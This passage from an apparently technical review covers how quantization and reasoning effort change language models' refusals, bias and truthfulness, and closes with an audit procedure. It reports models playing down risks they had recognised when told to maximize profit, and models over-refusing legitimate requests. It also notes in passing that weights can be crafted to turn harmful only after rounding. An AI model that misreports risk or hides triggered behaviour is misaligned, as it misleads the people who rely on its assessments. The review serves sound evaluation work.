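corrected rate = (measured rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Lee and colleagues add an interval that includes the uncertainty in q₀ and q₁. To compare two builds, the tester should estimate q₀ and q₁ separately for each, because the danger is that they differ between builds.

A claim that the failure rate is below a fixed limit needs its own correction. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) assume that the rate is at or above the limit, and certify a model only if the data reject that assumption. They convert the limit into the rate the judge would report if the true rate were exactly at the limit. For example, if the limit is 10% and the judge catches 60% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, the converted limit is 0.02 + 0.58 × 0.10, or 7.8%. They then lower this threshold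 further to allow for the small number of human labels. A tester who compared the judge's raw rate with 10% instead could pass a model whose true rate was almost 14%.

### What caused the shifts

A 4-bit build differs from its original by a small error in every weight. Refusal might be fragile, so that any errors of that size would shift it in the same direction for a given model. Or the direction might depend on the particular errors that rounding makes. Kaya tested this by building copies with errors of the same size but in a different pattern.

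The 4-bit build has weights W + E, where W is the original weights and E is the rounding error. Kaya made three copies with E shuffled among neighboring weights, three with E replaced by random Gaussian noise of the same overall size, and one with the sign of every error flipped (W − E). Two more copies used half and twice the real error. All the copies ran at 16 bits, including one with the real error added, which reproduced both shifts to within 1.4 points. The table gives each model's change in compliance, in points, on the test where it had shifted.

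| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, supplied opening | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Error with sign flipped | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Shuffled error, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The random versions averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, and neither average differed significantly from zero. Flipping the sign of the error reversed the estimated shift in both models. Neither reversed shift was significant by itself, but each differed clearly from the real build's shift. Scaling the error up or down changed the effect nearly in proportion.

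This is roughly what would happen if each weight had a small influence on refusal and the influences added up. Reversing every error in the weights would then reverse the total change in refusal, and halving every error would halve it. Random errors would cancel on average, though any one set of them could still change refusal. The model would have no general tendency to become more or less compliant when its weights are disturbed, and two 4-bit builds of it could shift differently because their errors differ.

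The evidence is weaker on whether rounding error is unusual among errors of its size. Kaya's intervals for the gap between the real build and the random average reflect the choice of prompts but not the uncertainty from having only six random draws. For Llama-3.2-3B, those draws ranged from −7.3 to +6.5, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The real shift of −10.3 lies outside that range, but by less than one standard deviation. The three shuffled copies alone averaged nearly half the real shift. A few in every hundred random disturbances might therefore affect the Llama model as much as rounding did. The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B, since none of its random draws moved compliance by more than 2.7 points.

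Anyone who uses a capability check in place of a safety test could miss a change like the one in the half-error copy of Llama-3.2-3B. Its loss on the probability measure was 0.005 per token, probably too small for such a check to detect, but its compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points.

Other ways of making a 4-bit build gave different results. AWQ, a method that uses sample text to choose the rounded values, reproduced the Qwen2.5-3B shift (+4.8 points) but not the Llama one (+1.0). Q4_K_M, a common format in the program llama.cpp, shifted neither model significantly, but it changed the label on 15.8% and 11.5% of prompts. Measuring the models' activations did not help predict which builds would shift. In both models the real error moved the activations along the refusal direction in a way that matched the change in behavior, but it also did so in tests where behavior stayed the same.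 For Qwen2.5-3B, several builds with unchanged compliance moved them nearly as far.

Kaya recommends using 8 bits where memory allows, since no 8-bit build shifted significantly after correction, and otherwise testing each 4-bit build against its original. Kaya tested only three models with 3 to 4 billion weights, so the size and direction of these shifts can't be assumed to hold for another model. Kaya was the only human labeler, and the main judge was a 4-bit build from the same family as one of the models tested. Each model also gave one reply per prompt and always chose the most likely next token, whereas deployed models usually pick among likely tokens at random. When Kaya turned that randomness on, two runs of the same 16-bit weights differed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B, nearly as many as a 16-bit run and a 4-bit run did. To measure how a model behaves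 as people use it, a tester should collect several replies per prompt from each build and compare the share of harmful replies on each prompt instead of a single label.

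## Testing quantized copies

Most people who run a 4-bit model use a file that someone else quantized, using one of several methods. Each method leaves a different pattern of errors in the weights, so safety results for one copy may not apply to another with the same number of bits.

### How two 4-bit builds come to differ

Round-to-nearest is the simplest method. It divides each layer's weights into groups, often of 64, and places sixteen evenly spaced values from the lowest weight in each group to the highest. It then rounds each weight to the closest of these values. Besides a 4-bit number for each weight, the file stores a step size and a starting point for each group. In the default format that Kaya tested, these bring the average to 4.5 bits per weight. With groups of 32, the average is 5 bits.

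Smaller groups limit the damage from unusually large weights. A group that runs from −0.8 to 0.7 has a step of 0.1. If the same group also contains a weight of 3.0, the step grows to about 0.25, and a weight of 0.337 rounds to 0.21 instead of 0.3.

GPTQ rounds weights in sequence, adjusting the remaining weights after each step to cancel the rounding error. To choose the adjustments, it runs sample text, called calibration data, through the model and records the inputs to each layer. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.337 and 0.237 on two inputs that are always equal in the calibration data. Only the sum of the weights, 0.574, matters there. Round-to-nearest gives 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 0.5. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0.3, adds the missing 0.037 to the second to make 0.274, and rounds that to 0.3. The sum is now 0.6, which is closer to the original. But on text where the two inputs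 have opposite signs, the difference between the weights matters. Round-to-nearest keeps that difference at 0.1, while GPTQ reduces it to zero.

AWQ uses calibration text to find the inputs with the largest values, because errors in the weights on those inputs do the most damage. It multiplies these weights by some factor before rounding and divides by the same factor when the model runs. For example, if weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, 0.337 becomes 0.3, an error of 0.037. Doubling it first gives 0.674, which rounds to 0.7, and halving that gives 0.35, an error of only 0.013. If the factor is too large, the scaled weight widens the rounding step for its whole group, which makes the other weights in the group less accurate.

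Both methods therefore favor whatever the calibration text exercises. That text is typically code and ordinary chat, so it may contain few requests that a model should refuse. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, a study of bias in quantized models, expresses the problem as an inequality. If a method distributes its precision as efficiently as possible, the error in the model's preference between two replies has a variance of at least

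θ‖s‖² / C,

where s measures how strongly each weight affects that preference, θ depends on how many bits are available, and C measures how much the model's performance on the calibration text depends on the same weights. A behavior with a low C gets little protection. Ferrara did not measure C for refusal or bias, and real methods are not perfectly efficient, so the inequality is a reason for concern rather than a prediction.

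*Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) directly tests the effect of calibration data, though on multiple-choice questions rather than safety. Its AWQ experiments covered eight models, three datasets and four choices of calibration data. The best choice depended on the dataset and the behavior the tester wanted to preserve, and a choice that worked well for GPTQ did not always work well for AWQ.

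GGUF is the file type that llama.cpp and related programs use. In a name such as Q4_K_M, the 4 is the nominal number of bits per weight and the M stands for a medium-sized mixture, in which some parts of the model get more bits than others. The actual average can differ from the nominal number. Ferrara found that a "2-bit" build of Qwen3.6-27B mixed nine formats and averaged 2.8 bits per weight, with about 2.1 in the feed-forward blocks, 3.6 in the attention blocks and 4.5 in the output layer. Makers of GGUF files can also use calibration text, so two files called Q4_K_M may hold different weights.

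Counting the bits accurately does not solve the problem either. Kaya's Q4_K_M builds averaged 5 bits per weight, the same as the round-to-nearest builds with groups of 32. For Qwen2.5-3B with a supplied opening, the round-to-nearest build complied 4.1 points more often than the original, while the Q4_K_M build showed no significant shift.

### Builds that kept their quality but lost refusals

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a developer can skip safety tests on a build that still performs well. The study covers six models from four families, with up to about 7 billion weights each. It includes 51 combinations of model and format: six baselines, 34 GGUF builds ranging from 8 bits down to 2, five 4-bit AWQ builds and six 4-bit GPTQ builds.

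Each row in the table below is based on 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The main quality measure is BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a reply's meaning with that of a reference answer. The safety prompts cover refusal, jailbreaks, truthfulness and bias. Every change in refusal rate is a whole multiple of 1/220, so that rate was probably measured on about 220 of the 468 safety prompts.

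Kadadekar labels a build "hidden-danger" if its quality is no more than 2 points below the baseline but its refusal rate is at least 10 points below it. Nine builds met this definition. A tenth, the 2-bit build of mistral-7b, narrowly missed it because its quality fell by 2.1 points.

| Model | Format | Change in quality | Change in refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama3.2-1b | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
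| llama3.2-1b | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| llama3.2-1b | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| llama3.2-3b | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| llama3.2-3b | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| mistral-7b | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| mistral-7b | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| mistral-7b | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| qwen2.5-7b | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds met the rule. The GPTQ build of llama3.2-1b refused 150 fewer prompts than its baseline, assuming there were 220 refusal prompts, yet it scored higher on quality. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of qwen2.5-1.5b also lost refusals, but their quality collapsed too, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

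GGUF builds with more bits did much better. By a judge's labels, no build at Q4_K_M or above changed its refusal rate by more than 2.7 points. The largest change was 8.2 points for Q3_K_S, 16.4 for Q2_K, 51.4 for GPTQ and 56.8 for AWQ. These results are encouraging for Q4_K_M but do not establish equivalence, because with 220 prompts and 10% churn, the 90% interval around a 2.7-point shift reaches 6.2 points, outside a 5-point margin. Kadadekar's full set of checks also rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds.

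The refusal losses in the table were measured by pattern matching, not by the judge. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3*, which describes the same experiment, defines this score as a search for about 15 text patterns. For the Q4_K_M build of mistral-7b, the two methods gave refusal rates 65 points apart. The choice of method also affects which builds count as dangerous. The Q3_K_S build of llama3.2-1b counted as dangerous with a loss of 13.6 points, but it would not have by the judge's labels, under which no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points. The largest AWQ and GPTQ losses are too big for the scoring method to explain. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 labels, and Kadadekar reports that its labels did not change the classification of any of the ten builds.

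The software is a bigger source of uncertainty. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in llama.cpp, the AWQ builds in AutoAWQ and the GPTQ builds in AutoGPTQ, but gave each model only one baseline, so some builds ran in a different program from the baseline. Programs can differ in the default system prompt and in the chat template, which marks where the user's message begins and ends. Either difference could change how often a model refuses. Both 4-bit builds of llama3.2-1b gained more than 8 points of quality, which is suspicious because rounding the weights should not improve a model that much. A difference in how the programs presented the prompts could explain both that gain and some of the lost refusals. Running the 16-bit model in each program would show how much of the change is due to rounding.

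### Cheaper substitutes for a safety test

A quality score averages over tasks like summarization and coding, which give a model almost no reason to refuse, so it has no direct connection to refusal. Kadadekar looked for an indirect connection by correlating quality measures with safety measures across the builds of each of six models. For all 36 pairs of measures, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. Nearly every pair would split this way by chance if the measures were unrelated, because all six models would show the same sign only once in 32 times. The result shows that there is no dependable link between quality and safety here, but it doesn't show that the link reverses from one model family to another. The individual hidden-danger builds are better evidence against relying on quality.

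Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, can also miss a loss of safety. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that quantized models could keep a low perplexity while their safety declined considerably.

Another possible shortcut is to examine the activations. Kadadekar tried four such probes on the AWQ and GPTQ builds and their 16-bit originals, 17 models in all. One measured the change in the model's uncertainty about its first token, and another checked whether its confidence still matched its accuracy. Neither separated the dangerous builds from the others. The third compared each build's refusal direction with the original's. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, stayed above 0.97 in every build, including those that had lost most of their refusals. The direction can stay nearly the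 same while the activations move along it less or later layers respond to it differently. The fourth probe showed that neurons associated with harmful prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of dangerous and harmless builds, so it could not distinguish them.

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) used a more elaborate probe in *Silent Alarm* to measure whether quantized models still recognize danger. Before the model begins its reply, the probe estimates from each layer's activations which words the model is ready to produce. They counted the words related to danger and refusal for 313 harmful requests and 320 harmless ones that sound alarming. The score is the probability that a random harmful request produces more of these words than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

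Qwen3-8B scored 0.979 at 16 bits. Across six models, 8-bit rounding changed the score by about 0.01 at most. Rounding to 4 bits lowered the score of Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, from 0.895 to 0.854, and changed the scores of four others by less than 0.01. It raised the score of the sixth, a copy of Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed, from 0.593 to 0.679, perhaps because rounding partly undid the removal.

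Prosvirnin and colleagues also counted words associated with compliance. At 4 bits, these became relatively more common on harmful requests in the three ordinary Qwen3 models. However, the rate of harmful answers at 4 bits did not rise in any of the six models, so their behavioral test does not support their conclusion that increased compliance is the main vulnerability of quantized models.

Kadadekar had more success with the wording of refusals. Dangerous builds tended to lose their stock openings and to refuse in longer and more varied ways. The Refusal Template Stability Index, or RTSI, combines four features of that wording: how common the most frequent opening is, how many different openings there are, how evenly refusals are spread among them, and how long refusals are. The score is

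RTSI = Σ wᵢ φᵢ,

where φᵢ is the size of the change in feature i from the baseline, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is a weight based on how strongly that feature correlates with lost refusals. The GPTQ build of llama3.2-1b scored 0.43. A cutoff of 0.10 flagged all ten builds in the table above and cleared 23 of the 45 non-baseline builds.

The screen has not been tested on new data. Kadadekar took the weights, the rescaling and the cutoff from the same 45 builds. Leaving out one build at a time and refitting gave the same result, but this recalculated only the weights and the rescaling. The features and the cutoff still came from all 45 builds. Catching ten out of ten is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. Even if the screen works on new data, it saves little effort, because it needs a build's replies to harmful requests, and a tester who has those replies can count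 the refusals.

### Different models, different safest methods

Other studies do not support a general ranking of quantization methods by safety, although Kadadekar's results might suggest avoiding AWQ and GPTQ. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) tested 66 quantized variants and found no method that was consistently safest. In its tests, methods that continue training a model with the rounding in place gave less safe results than methods that round a finished model.

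An earlier version of their study shows how the ranking changes between two models. The researchers gave each build 1,067 English prompts, chosen because a model was likely to decline them, and a judge labeled the replies. The table gives the share of safe replies. QUIK leaves some of the most important weights unrounded. QUIP# and AQLM replace short runs of weights with the closest match from a list of patterns.

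| Build | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| 4-bit QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| 4-bit QUIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| 2-bit AQLM | 89.0% | 77.9% |
| 2-bit QUIP# | 84.3% | 70.1% |

Among the 4-bit builds, QUIK was the safest for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Llama's 2-bit AQLM build gave more safe replies than its 4-bit QUIP# build, so the number of bits did not determine the order either.

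Five linguists also labeled replies from some of the Llama builds. They marked 7.4% of the original's replies as unsafe and 0.7% as errors, such as gibberish or repeated text. For the 2-bit QUIP# build, those figures were 13.5% and 6.3%. The share of safe replies fell by 11.8 points, but errors accounted for nearly half of that drop.

Multiple-choice testing did not detect even a deliberate removal of refusals. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a copy of Llama with its refusal direction removed. Only 63.3% of its replies were safe, but it scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, the same as the original model. A model can identify the safe answer and still write an unsafe one.

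### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

Ferrara compared multiple-choice and open-ended measures of bias as quantization reduced the number of bits. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, in builds ranging from 16 bits to about one. Its refusal rate on direct harmful requests hardly changed, at 97.9% with 16 bits and 97.7% to 98.4% in the compressed builds. False refusals on XSTest stayed at 33 to 34%, and accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions stayed near 97%.

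The open-ended test contained 320 requests in eight languages, including one for advice on how to schedule a workshop in Lisbon and Havana. Claude Sonnet 5, a model from another company, judged the answers and found stereotypes in 23.8% of them at 5.2 bits, 26.7% at 2.8 bits and 26.6% at 1.1 bits. A build could pass the refusal and multiple-choice tests while giving stereotyped answers to about a quarter of these requests.

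These numbers do not show that compression caused the stereotypes, because Ferrara reports no open-ended rate for the 16-bit model to compare them with. The rate also barely changes from about 5 bits to 1. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), an essay about the results, Ferrara writes that compression alone accounts for whatever changes. That would be a fair reading of a difference between builds, but the 24 to 27% is a total rate, not an increase over the original. Tests of five other model families suggest that much of the stereotyping was there before compression. The independent judge gave every family a rate of 20 to 30%, and no family's rate changed significantly between 8 bits and 2. Since 8-bit builds usually behave much like their originals, the 16-bit models would probably have had similar rates. With only 60 answers per build, the tests could have missed moderate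 increases.

A second benchmark, CEB, gives better evidence that compression can increase bias. The independent judge found biased continuations in 13.5% of about 960 answers at 4 bits and 23.0% at 2 bits. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval for this increase is about 6 to 13 percentage points. The rate at 1 bit was 37.6%, but that model was built separately, so comparing the 4-bit and 2-bit results is fairer. There was no 16-bit result for this benchmark either.

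The measured amount of bias depends heavily on the judge. On the first open-ended test, Qwen3-8B labeled only 4.2%, 5.3% and 7.8% of the same Qwen answers as stereotyped, a low but rising rate, whereas the rate based on Claude's labels was high and flat. On CEB, the Qwen3-8B judge found a bias rate of 3.5% at 4 bits, about a quarter of Claude's figure, and 21.9% at 2 bits, nearly as high as Claude's. A judge that misses more bias in one build than in another can exaggerate the difference between them.

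Some of the flagged answers are also debatable. One user asked for a paragraph praising the dedication of a team that included colleagues from Bolivia and Ecuador. The one-bit build praised those colleagues' dedication, creativity and team spirit, and both judges counted this as endorsing a stereotype.

Ferrara explains why refusals might survive when open-ended answers do not. Let m be the margin by which the original model's scores favor the safe continuation. Rounding changes this margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ, which doubles with each bit removed. The chance that the model switches to the unsafe continuation is then

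Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve below a point. Suppose σ is 0.5 at 4 bits and 2 at 2 bits. With a margin of 4, the chance is practically zero at 4 bits and 2.3% at 2 bits. With a margin of 0.5, it is 16% and 40%. Safety training probably gives blunt harmful requests a wide margin, while few developers train a model directly to avoid volunteering stereotypes.

The formula treats the error as random, so it is less useful for predicting what a particular build will do. A build's errors are fixed and can shift its responses to many prompts in the same direction, as they did in Kaya's experiments.

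### Truthfulness

Evidence on truthfulness is thinner. Kharinaev and colleagues asked questions from HotPotQA and supplied three passages with each, only one of which contained the needed facts. Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 68.4% of the time at 16 bits, 65.5 to 67.2% in its 4-bit builds and 61.7 to 65.3% in its 2-bit builds. Mistral-7B started at 71.8% and stayed above 67% in every build except the 4-bit QUIK one, where accuracy fell to 51.9%. In that build, a separate score for how well replies agreed with the passages barely changed, from 0.549 to 0.537, so a tester who used only that score would have missed the 20-point drop in accuracy.

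Kadadekar included TruthfulQA, but the two judges agreed on only 73.8% of its labels, compared with 98.0% on BBQ. Small changes in truthfulness are hard to interpret when the judges disagree that often.

*Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025) comes closer to testing honesty. It has quantized models classify statements as true or false under instructions to be honest, be neutral or lie, with several wordings of each. If a quantized model answers correctly under neutral instructions but repeats falsehoods more readily than the original when told to lie, it has become easier to push into lying. Testers need to give the original the same instructions, because a model that lies on request may just be good at following instructions.

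### Why audits disagree

Two of these studies tested Llama-3.2-3B and got different results. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds refused 21 to 23 points less often than the baseline. Kaya's AWQ build showed no significant change on jailbreak prompts, and Kaya's GPTQ build complied with them 5.2 points less often than the original model. The studies used different prompts, different scoring and different software to make and run the builds, so knowing the model and quantization method is not enough to predict a result.

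Model size may explain some of the disagreement. In Kadadekar's study, refusal rates fell by 62 to 68 points in the AWQ and GPTQ builds of the 1-billion-weight Llama, 21 to 23 points in the 3-billion-weight Llama builds, and 12 to 16 points in the mistral-7b builds. Ferrara's 27-billion-weight model kept its refusals even at about one bit per weight. But this comparison mixes model families, methods and prompts. Ferrara's direct requests were also easy enough that the original model refused nearly all of them, so they might not have revealed a moderate weakening. Testing several sizes of one family with the same method and difficult prompts would show more clearly whether size matters.

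The choice of prompts can change how much safety a quantized copy appears to lose. Kharinaev and colleagues tested the same Llama AWQ build on two sets of open-ended safety prompts. Its share of safe replies was 0.6 percentage points below the original model's on XSafety, an existing set, and 3.6 points below on a harder subset they had selected from it. According to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), quantization changed models' answers to harmful questions less in English than in other languages, on average across five methods. An English-only audit could therefore miss a loss of safety that affects people using other languages.

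Judges also contribute to the differences in results, as the 65-point gap in refusal rates and the conflicting stereotype rates show. Most of these audits tested only one build of each model in each format, so errors specific to each file may explain part of the disagreement. Someone can also choose a model's weights so that it behaves safely at full precision and harmfully after rounding.

### A test order for a new build

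The cheapest checks come first, along with any whose failure would make the later results meaningless.

1. Record the exact file, its maker, the method and, if the maker discloses it, the calibration text. Divide the total size of the weights in bits by the number of weights to get the real precision.

2. Run the build and its 16-bit original in the same program, with the same chat template and system prompt. If the build needs a different program, run the original in both and compare those two results first.

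3. Check that the build works on ordinary prompts. Kaya's GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B was so badly broken that it had to be excluded, although the AWQ build of the same model worked. Passing this check does not replace any of the later ones.

4. Give the original, the build and an 8-bit null the same harmful requests and the same harmless lookalikes. Include jailbreaks and requests that the original refuses only some of the time. A 5-point margin at 10% churn takes at least 343 prompts of each kind.

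5. Have a judge label the replies, with a separate label for gibberish. Then read the pairs on which the two builds received different labels, plus a random sample of the others.

6. Test open-ended bias and truthfulness, and repeat the harmful requests in the main languages of the build's users. Run the original on everything, because a rate for the build alone cannot show what rounding changed.

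7. Confirm any important shift on new prompts before reporting it. If the maker replaces the file, start again from the first step, even if the name and the number of bits are the same.

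## Testing across levels of reasoning effort

Changing the effort level, unlike rounding, leaves the model's weights unchanged. A tester can compare two effort levels the same way as two builds. The new difficulty is that a higher level does not always produce more reasoning, so a test of two levels may not compare different amounts of reasoning.

Effort levels and token budgets also need different tests, because a level can affect any reply, while a budget affects only replies whose reasoning would have exceeded it. If a model usually spends 300 tokens reasoning about a harmful request, raising its budget from 4,000 to 16,000 will change nothing, so finding no difference will mean very little. A tiny budget is riskier because it can cut off the reasoning before the model considers whether to refuse.

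Switching reasoning off can make an agent take more steps. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks GPT-5.6-luna solved at every level of reasoning effort, the agent called the model an average of 21.5 times with reasoning off and 5.4 times at low effort. More steps give an agent more opportunities to do something harmful, so safety tests of agents should count steps as well as reasoning tokens.

### Checking that the reasoning changed

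In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) asked claude-opus-5 to choose between two options in 18 harmless dilemmas, such as candor versus care, and to answer with a single letter. They repeated each dilemma 40 times at each of five effort levels, for 720 replies per level. They set the effort level and left the model's other reasoning options at their defaults, as many developers would.

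| Effort level | Replies with visible reasoning, out of 720 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 0 | 0% |
| High | 24 | 3.3% |
| Extra high | 81 | 11% |
| Max | 157 | 21.8% |

In this test, replies at low and medium effort contained no visible reasoning, so comparing them would not have shown its effect. The model's choices hardly changed between low and max effort, but that is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning because 563 of the 720 replies at max effort contained no visible reasoning either.

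Suppose that effort affects safety only through visible reasoning, that a share p of replies contains some, and that reasoning changes the unsafe-response rate on those replies by d points. The measured shift is then

shift = p × d.

At high effort, p was 3.3%. Even if reasoning had turned every one of the replies that used it from harmful to harmless, the overall rate of harmful replies would have fallen by only 3.3 points, which is inside a 5-point equivalence margin. At max effort, a 20-point effect of reasoning would change the overall rate by only 4.4 points, also inside the margin. Both comparisons could therefore pass an equivalence test and still provide almost no evidence about how the model behaves when it reasons.

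The share of replies with reasoning also depends on details a tester might not think to record. In another batch at max effort, Won and colleagues wrote the dilemmas in Korean and switched reasoning on explicitly, and the same model reasoned in 492 of 720 replies. An older model, claude-opus-4-8, reasoned in 562 of 720 replies in English but only 150 of 717 in Korean. In an earlier Korean batch, the older model reasoned in 32 of 40 replies to one dilemma and in none of its replies to nine others. A harmful request may prompt more reasoning than a harmless dilemma that needs only a one-letter answer, but a tester has to count the replies with reasoning to find out.

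The tester should record how many reasoning tokens and tool calls each reply used and whether the model finished. Providers charge for reasoning tokens, so the count is often available even when the reasoning text is hidden. Next to each effort level's name, the report should give the median number of reasoning tokens and the share of replies with no reasoning.

It is better to keep every prompt in the paired comparison, including those the model answered without reasoning, and, where the provider allows it, to add a configuration that forces the model to reason. Dropping the replies without reasoning, or comparing them with the other replies at the same effort level, can mislead because the model determines which prompts it reasons about, and these may be the harder ones.

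### Harm that takes reasoning to notice

More reasoning effort improves safety most on requests whose harm is hard to see. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) took 100 requests from AdvBench and split each into two to four fragments, none of which stated the whole request. They scattered the fragments through text from books and asked the model to describe the complete procedure. To refuse, the model had to find the fragments, combine them and notice that the result was harmful. A judge scored each reply from 1 to 5, and a reply counted as unsafe only if it scored 5, meaning that it fulfilled the harmful request.

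The table gives the share of safe replies from gpt-oss-120b, averaged over three ways of splitting the requests.

| Surrounding text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

Medium and high effort look interchangeable with no surrounding text, but they are 23 points apart with 64,000 tokens of it. Ordinary prompts would not have shown this difference either. When the harmful request appeared whole, the model gave safe replies 98 to 100% of the time at its recommended settings, so high effort had almost no room to improve the result.

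Fu and colleagues then examined the reasoning of the smaller gpt-oss-20b on fragments in 16,000 tokens of text. Its average reasoning grew from 311 characters at low effort to 3,884 at high effort, and its share of safe replies rose from 7% to 76%. The share of replies in which the model combined the fragments but failed to recognize the harm fell from 73% to 13%. The share in which it gave a warning and then complied fell only from 20% to 10%. Most of the improvement therefore came with better recognition of harm, although reading the reasoning cannot prove that recognition caused it.

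These figures are not refusal rates, because a reply with a score of 4 counts as safe. The study also does not compare false refusals across effort levels, so some of the gain could come from a greater readiness to refuse. Fu and colleagues wrote harmless versions of the fragmented requests, and gpt-oss-20b worked out the hidden aim of at least 95% of them. Running these versions at every effort level would show whether the model gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones as effort increases.

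Reasoning may also help a model resist pressure to play down a risk. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) gave models the role of a financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model read a document with an ambiguous warning sign and a reassuring comment from an in-house expert. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters. Some system prompts also told the model that its primary objective was to maximize profit.

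This is close to a proper test of honesty, because the model assesses the same facts with and without a reason to misrepresent them. Across eight models, the profit instruction raised the share of assessments that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and lowered the share that recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. In nearly every case, the model acknowledged the risk in its reasoning, so it had not overlooked it.

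In a small follow-up, So varied the effort level for five of the models. The profit instruction raised o4-mini's rate of dismissing risks by about 20 points at low and default effort but by only 3 points at high effort. This difference could be noise, because there were only ten trials for each combination. Even if each rate came from 30 trials, ten for each of three documents, the 17-point difference would have a standard error of up to 18 points. The paper gives no separate figure for Grok 3 Mini, the other model in the follow-up that had been susceptible in the main experiment. The result is a good reason to run a larger test before relying on high effort.

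### When reasoning lowers the refusal rate

Reasoning made models refuse less on a different kind of request. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested eight models on 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's, and on 192 control requests that shift no power but that models still often refuse. Each model received every request with reasoning off and at two effort levels. Compared with reasoning off, the odds of refusal were 0.31 times as high at the first effort level and 0.21 times as high at the second.

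Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so these are not falls of 69 and 79 points. If p is the refusal rate with reasoning off and R is the odds ratio, the new rate is

R × p / (1 − p + R × p).

A baseline refusal rate of 20% is realistic because, with reasoning off, the 24 models in the main study refused 20.3% of the control requests and 23.6% of requests to take power from someone else. From a 20% baseline, refusal falls to 7.2% at the first level of reasoning effort and 5.0% at the second. The 95% intervals for the odds ratios are wide, corresponding to refusal rates of 2.7% to 18.0% at the first level and 2.0% to 11.9% at the second.

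This conversion applies to one prompt on a typical model. Because prompts and models differ so much, the average refusal rate across all of them falls by less than the formula implies. The differences between models matter more than the average. At the second level, grok-4.3's refusals of power grabs fell by 41 points, while those of gpt-5.6-terra, inkling and gemini-3.1-flash-lite changed by at most one point. The amount of reasoning with "reasoning on" also varied widely, from a median of 84 tokens per reply for gpt-5.6-terra at low effort to 3,427 for deepseek-v4-pro at high effort.

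Whether these models became less safe depends on which refusals disappeared. None of the power-shifting requests involves harmful or illegal means. In one, a senior partner at an architecture practice wants help making the case for becoming managing partner, and refusing that would be a mistake. In another, the head of a national records commission wants to replace a citizens' assembly as the sole authority on contested facts. With reasoning off, 18 of the 24 models refused to help with this, and many people would want them to refuse. The control requests are just as varied, and include both dark fiction and a request from someone planning to exceed a prescribed dose of medication.

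A fall in refusals from 20% to 7% could therefore come mostly from requests the models should help with or mostly from requests they should refuse. To find out which, a tester would have to label each request in advance, then calculate discriminability and the criterion for each effort level. Martorell and colleagues compared effort levels only by type of request, and each type includes some requests that should be refused and some that shouldn't.

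Reasoning may help some models recognize that a harmless-looking request is harmful and that an alarming one is fine. This could explain both this study and the one with scattered fragments, since refusals would rise in one test and fall in the other. But a tester cannot assume that reasoning has this effect, because none of the four open models that Ri and colleagues tested improved on both kinds of prompt.

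### Mixed results from switching reasoning on

Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning, so testers can compare the two modes using the same weights. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this for several model sizes, using 1,128 harmful requests. Reasoning made the smallest model (0.6 billion weights) and the largest (235 billion) riskier. It made the mid-sized models safer. They refused more often, and their answers were less dangerous and harder to act on.

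Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to large models being too eager to help and treating harmful requests as if they had a legitimate purpose. The evidence for an effect of size is thin because it depends on a single large model, which also differs from most of the others in running only some of its weights for each token. This design does not explain the reversal by itself, because a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model that shares it had the best overall safety score of the 19 reasoning models in the study. The refusal rates are also less reliable because Gao and colleagues detected refusals by searching for set phrases.

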